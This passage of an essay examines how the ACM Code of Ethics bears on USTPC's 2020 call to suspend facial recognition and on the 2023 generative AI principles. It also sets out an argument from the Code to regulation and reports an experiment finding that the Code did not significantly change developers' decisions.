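On 30 June 2020 USTPC addressed both harm and fairness in a statement on facial recognition. According to ACM (2020), it called on governments and private users to suspend the technology immediately wherever they knew, or could reasonably foresee, that it would harm people's human or legal rights. The suspension was to last until proper controls were in place. The committee had concluded that facial recognition too often produced results biased by ethnicity, race, gender and other characteristics, and that its use had often compromised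 people's rights to privacy, employment, justice and personal liberty. James Hendler, then the committee's chair, said that the technology had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not yet reliable enough where lives, livelihoods or liberty were at stake.

This is a harder case for the Code than redress or testing, because USTPC asked a whole class of users to stop. ACM's announcement gives bias and the violation of rights as the grounds. It does not mention the Code, but the committee may have cited it in the statement itself. The announcement also presents the accompanying principles on accuracy, transparency, governance, risk management and accountability as a possible basis for future standards and regulations.

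Parts of the Code could support a suspension. Principle 2.5, the rule against deploying systems with unpredictable risks, applies only in part, because researchers had already measured some of the bias. Matthews cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men. These figures do not measure the reliability of a police search, which tries to identify a person rather than classify a face by gender. Principle 2.9 is closer. Its guidance is that if misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". However, that advice comes at the end of guidance on computer security, and "may be" is much weaker than a call for immediate suspension.

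A professional could conclude from these passages and Principle 1.4 that she should refuse to build facial recognition for the police. To reach USTPC's position, she would also have to conclude that police forces and companies should suspend their use of it. The preamble partly supports this step, since it addresses "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which could include a police chief. But guidance for a police chief is different from a suspension that applies to the whole force.

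The security industry disputed the committee's view of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy* reports that the Security Industry Association, a trade group, wrote to the leaders of both houses of Congress in favour of rules on transparency, purpose and accuracy. The association argued that organisations could avoid algorithmic bias by using the results of NIST's tests of facial recognition products. A vendor could defend this approach under the Code, which tells professionals to follow generally accepted best practices. If the tests identified a product with equally low error rates for every group, USTPC's objection about bias would be much weaker for that product. Its objection about privacy would remain, because a system that identifies everyone accurately can still track people who have done nothing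 wrong.

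## The public good, generative AI and the case for regulation

In the Code, avoiding harm and being fair are parts of a wider aim, the public good. Any argument for regulation based on the Code depends on that aim, because the public good concerns everyone computing affects, not only the people a professional works for.

### The public good in the Code

The preamble gives priority to the public good but does not define the term. The second draft of the revision called the public good "a primary consideration", which would have let a professional rank an employer's interests equally with the public's. ACM (2017) changed this to "the primary consideration" in the third draft.

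Most of the meaning of "the public good" in the ACM Code comes from Principles 1.1, 3.1 and 3.7. Under Principle 1.1, everyone has a stake in computing, and professionals should use their skills to benefit society, its members and the environment. They should promote human rights and protect people's autonomy. When the interests of groups conflict, the less advantaged should receive "increased attention and priority". Principle 3.1 makes the public good an explicit consideration at every stage of a system's life, from research to disposal.

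Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure, for example in healthcare, education or government. Leaders of the organisations that develop these systems should provide fair access, including for people who may have been excluded. Professionals should monitor how much society depends on a system, because their organisation's duties are likely to change as adoption grows. In a fictional case from ACM's booklet, a company called Corazón makes a heart implant that quickly gains market share. The analysis treats this success as integration into the infrastructure of society and presents the company's work with charities to supply poorer patients favourably.

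The Code gives the less advantaged "increased", but not absolute, priority, and does not specify how large a benefit to other people would outweigh it. Disadvantaged people may also be on both sides of a conflict. For example, a chatbot that replaces low-paid call centre workers may give free advice to people who cannot afford a lawyer. The preamble recommends open discussion and a decision process accountable to everyone affected, which helps to identify such conflicts but does not resolve them.

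### The eight principles on generative AI

The generative AI principles of June 2023 apply similar ideas to one technology. According to ACM SIGAI, the committees took nine principles from the 2022 statement and wrote four new ones. The table lists the four new principles first, then the four that the committees adapted.

| Principle | What the committees ask for | Nearest part of the Code | Main difference |
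|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment and use | Risk levels, and legal limits where needed to minimise harm | 2.5 and 2.9: in some cases, do not deploy | The Code leaves the decision to professionals |
| Ownership | Updated intellectual property law | 1.5: respect creative work | The Code relies on the law as it stands |
| Personal data control | A way to opt out | 1.6: consent, correction and deletion | The Code is stricter |
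| Correctability | Public repositories where people can record errors | 1.2: undo unintended harm; 1.6: correct personal data | The Code requires no public record |
| Transparency | Disclosure that a system uses generative AI | 1.3: disclose capabilities, limitations and problems | The Code covers more than the use of AI |
| Auditability and contestability | Records that allow audits and challenges | 1.4: redress; 2.4: professional review | The Code requires no records |
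| Environmental impact | Agreed ways to measure and reduce it | 1.1: promote sustainability | The Code has no call for measurement |
| Security and privacy | Protection against new kinds of attack and data leak | 2.9: build secure systems; 1.6: protect data | Close match |

The principle on personal data is the most surprising of the eight. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, the committees suggested that AI systems should let people opt out, which allows a company to use someone's data until that person objects. Principle 1.6 of the Code instead calls for informed consent to automatic data collection, and for further consent before anyone uses personal information for a new purpose. If someone posts about an illness in a patients' forum, a developer who follows the Code should ask before training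 a model on the post. Under the committees' principle, the developer could use it unless the patient had already found out and objected.

The two texts can be consistent if the opt-out is a legal minimum and the Code sets a higher standard for professionals. Even then, a developer who offered only the opt-out could satisfy the committees and fall short of Principle 1.6. If the committees had derived the opt-out from the Code, they would probably have started from consent, or explained why consent is impractical at this scale.

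### Creators' rights and exceptions for the public good

According to Baker Botts' summary, the committees called for intellectual property law that protects human creation without restricting access to data too much. Principle 1.5 contains the same tension. People who create something of value "should expect to gain value from their work", so professionals should credit them and respect copyrights, patents and licences. The guidance also says that the public good requires some exceptions to a creator's control, and that professionals should not "unduly oppose reasonable uses" of their own works.

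Suppose a programmer publishes code under a licence that requires attribution, and a company trains a coding assistant on it. Principle 1.5 requires the company's engineers to respect the licence and credit her. If she is a computing professional, she also has a duty not to unduly oppose a reasonable use, but the two sides dispute whether training is one. A novelist in the same position would have no duty to accept reasonable uses, because the Code does not cover novelists.

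Principle 1.5 is also of limited help in reforming the law, because it relies on existing law. It directs professionals to respect existing copyrights, and it cites custom and law as recognising the exceptions. It therefore cannot settle how far a legislature should extend copyright to training data. The duty to give credit, however, does not depend on copyright, so a developer could owe credit even for lawful training. A published list of sources might meet this duty where credit for each output is impossible.

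### Benefits that "substantially outweigh" the harm

The committees' most demanding test is in the principle on limits, under which no high-risk system should operate without safeguards and a clear consensus among the relevant stakeholders that its benefits will "substantially outweigh" its potential negative impacts. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Matthews, who also helped to write this document, gave examples of uses that worried her less, such as writing a poem with ChatGPT or using it to polish a text on a subject the user knows well enough to check for errors.

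The test is stricter than the 2022 statement, which required risks to be proportional to the problem and stakeholders to understand the trade-offs. It is also stricter than the Code in one respect, because Principle 1.2 requires professionals to minimise harm and justify any intentional harm but sets no margin by which benefits must exceed harm.

A hypothetical case shows how far the Code helps in weighing benefits against harms. A hospital gives discharge instructions only in English. A generative AI system would translate them for the 10,000 patients a year who speak other languages. It would prevent 200 readmissions by helping patients understand how to take their medicines, but cause 20 through mistranslation. Of those 20, 15 would be among the 300 patients who speak a language with little training data, and the system would prevent only 6 readmissions in that group. Those 300 patients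 would be worse off as a group than they are now.

Principle 1.1 draws attention to these 300 patients, and Principle 1.2 requires the developers to reduce the harm. Together they support leaving this language out and paying for interpreters instead. For the other 9,700 patients, the system would prevent 194 readmissions and cause 5. The Code therefore improves the decision by separating out a badly affected group that the average hides. However, it does not set a threshold for how many readmissions the system must prevent for each one it causes. If the system caused 60 readmissions among the 9,700 instead of 5, the Code would not determine whether a ratio of roughly three to one was still enough.

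Baeza-Yates and Matthews had left such questions to professionals, who should decide on trade-offs by drawing on their knowledge of the field and consulting stakeholders. They noted that a missed diagnosis may be much worse than a false alarm in some areas of health care, whereas in criminal justice a false positive can put an innocent person in prison. Their approach is close to the Code's reliance on judgement. The consensus required in 2023 gives part of the decision to the people affected, so the 300 patients could object to the system even though its overall figures are good. But anyone who counts as a relevant stakeholder could also block a useful system for reasons of their own.

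### An argument from the Code to regulation

The committees did not publish an argument that starts from the Code and ends with regulation, but their texts contain most of the parts. It could run as follows:

1. Computing professionals must put the public good first.
2. Individual professionals and market forces cannot secure the public good by themselves.
3. Securing it also requires rules that bind institutions.
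4. Professionals should therefore support such rules, and lawmakers should adopt them.

Anyone who accepts the Code should accept the first step, although Principle 3.1 applies it to "professional computing work", which may not include campaigning for a law. Principle 1.1 extends it by describing the duty to benefit society as one that professionals have "both individually and collectively", and a policy committee is one way of acting collectively. Principle 2.5 adds a special responsibility to give the public objective evaluations and testimony.

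Baeza-Yates and Matthews provide the reasoning for the second step's claim about markets. They doubted that market forces would lead companies to balance risks to individuals and society where the companies' own interests were different. That condition matters because those interests sometimes coincide. A bank loses money if its model turns away people who would have repaid, so it has a commercial reason to correct the error. It has much less reason to pay for an appeals process for the people it rejects.

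The Volkswagen emissions scandal supports the part about individuals. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recount that software engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. The excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States, and the scandal had cost the company $30 billion by the time of their paper.

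The committees also warned in 2023 that existing ways of avoiding harm from generative AI "likely will not suffice". They did not mention codes of ethics in that sentence, but a professional code is one existing way to avoid harm, so they may have called for new measures partly because documents like the Code were not enough.

The failure of markets and individuals is not enough to establish the third step, since regulation can fail too. Emissions limits already applied to Volkswagen, and its software evaded them. Regulators could have acted sooner if the engineers had reported what they knew, so the law depended on conduct that the Code calls for. The booklet's fictional cases also support arguments both for and against relying on regulation. In the case of Rogue Services, which hosts malware, ACM notes that stronger law in the host country would have allowed solutions less risky than a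 destructive worm. In another case, a company builds a content filter to help schools and libraries comply with a US law on protecting children. Activist groups manipulate the user feedback from which the filter learns, and it begins to block pages on vaccination, climate change and gay marriage. The filter still serves the law's purpose, but ACM finds that it causes harm and discriminates.

The fourth step has some support in Principle 3.7. When there are no appropriate standards of care for systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, computing professionals "have a duty to ensure they are developed". This is the closest the Code comes to a duty to make rules, and USTPC's work could be seen as fulfilling it. However, a standard of care could be a technical standard or an industry's accepted practice rather than a law. Baeza-Yates and Matthews were also cautious, writing that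 public policies were necessary "to require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, explainability and auditability, and they left liability to the law.

The argument from the Code to regulation is weakest with lawmakers, who have never agreed to the Code. A senator who opposes AI regulation can ignore the Code without contradicting herself, and it gives her no reason to accept USTPC's conclusion. The committee would have to persuade her with evidence about harm and about what a rule would achieve. The Code does give the committee's members a reason to offer that evidence.

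ACM's other policy writing from 2023 also starts from the evidence. ACM's Technology Policy Council, a separate body from USTPC, publishes short briefings called TechBriefs. According to ACM SIGAI, the Council's TechBrief on generative AI called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response, with controls proportionate to the risk at every stage from design to deployment. It cited the large-scale risks that rapid commercialisation creates for individuals, society and the planet. A statement on software that detects AI-written text, still in preparation that September, warned schools and employers not to treat a detector's result as proof, because no detector was then reliable enough to decide someone's career. ACM SIGAI's summaries of the two documents do not mention the Code.

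### A code for individuals

One objection to the whole argument is that ACM wrote the Code, according to the booklet, "as a guide for ethical excellence for individual computing professionals". A rule that suits a person may not suit a company or a state. For example, an engineer can refuse an assignment on grounds of conscience, but a regulator that bans a product has to define it, gather evidence and allow appeals.

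The booklet partly answers this. It recommends that organisations consult the Code when they write their policies, make the public good the primary consideration in their projects and bring in people trained in fields such as sociology and philosophy. Its cases judge companies directly, and the analysis of the content filter concludes that the company must correct the problems. In 2018, Xconomy also read the Code as urging companies and their staff to hold back some products whose ill effects they could not reduce. But all of this concerns organisations that choose to follow the Code, and it does not show that a legislature should impose its standards on those that do not.

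The Code also does not determine which policy to adopt. A legislature worried about medical chatbots could require approval before release, or make companies pay for injuries afterwards or publish the chatbots' error rates. A professional could defend any of these as serving the public good. In *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, software engineer Graham Lee (2026) applied the Code to coding assistants. He remarked that someone can follow a set of ethical rules and others may still disagree with the result. He offered his own reading and invited others to give theirs.

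A defender of the argument can reply that the Code still rules out some policies. A law that prevented patients from challenging a chatbot's errors would conflict with the sentence on redress in Principle 1.4. The choice among the remaining policies depends on facts about cost, enforcement and error rates, which no code of ethics could contain.

### An experiment on whether the Code changes decisions

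Another objection is that the Code may not influence even the people it was written for. McNamara and colleagues tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They wrote short scenarios based on dilemmas from an online forum for programmers, added others from an earlier study of business students and kept 11. They preferred scenarios that had divided a pilot group, reasoning that people don't need a code to make easy choices.

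Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM Code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. The students received the second draft of the revised Code because ACM had not yet finished the revision. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

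The Code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or for professionals. In a scenario based on a dispute between the self-driving car companies Waymo and Uber, 5 of the 49 professionals who had seen the Code would have copied company data to a personal drive to work at home, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not. In the scenario modelled on Volkswagen, the published counts imply that 21 professionals in each group were willing to write software that evades a test.

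With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the scenario about reporting a problem, 71% of those who had seen the Code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others, but the researchers could not distinguish this gap from chance. They measured what people said they would do, after a single exposure to the text. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the Code adds to a general appeal to ethics. In other fields, several studies that McNamara and colleagues cite found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two found no significant effect.

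Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen scandal in the scenario, and none of them would have built the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to build it. The researchers suggested that stories of real consequences might be another way to influence developers. However, they did not randomly assign students to know the story, and students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers' university, NC State (2018), quoted Emerson Murphy-Hill as saying that maintaining a robust code is admirable and asking what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

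The Code may help someone argue with a boss, a situation the experiment did not include. Pancake told Scientific American about a young programmer who, after reading the Code, felt ready to answer his boss if a similar request came up. He already objected to the request, and the Code gave him an argument and the authority of a profession. This is a single anecdote from the head of the organisation that wrote the Code, but a study of disputes at work could test the idea.

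If the Code has little effect on individuals, the second step of the argument for regulation becomes stronger, because the public cannot rely on professionals' consciences alone. The Wisconsin Legislature distributed the paper by McNamara and colleagues at a study meeting in October 2024. The paper's experiment did not compare the Code with a legal duty, so it provides no evidence that legal rules would have changed the developers' answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a third group, told that the law requires them to report the problem and that an inspector may check.
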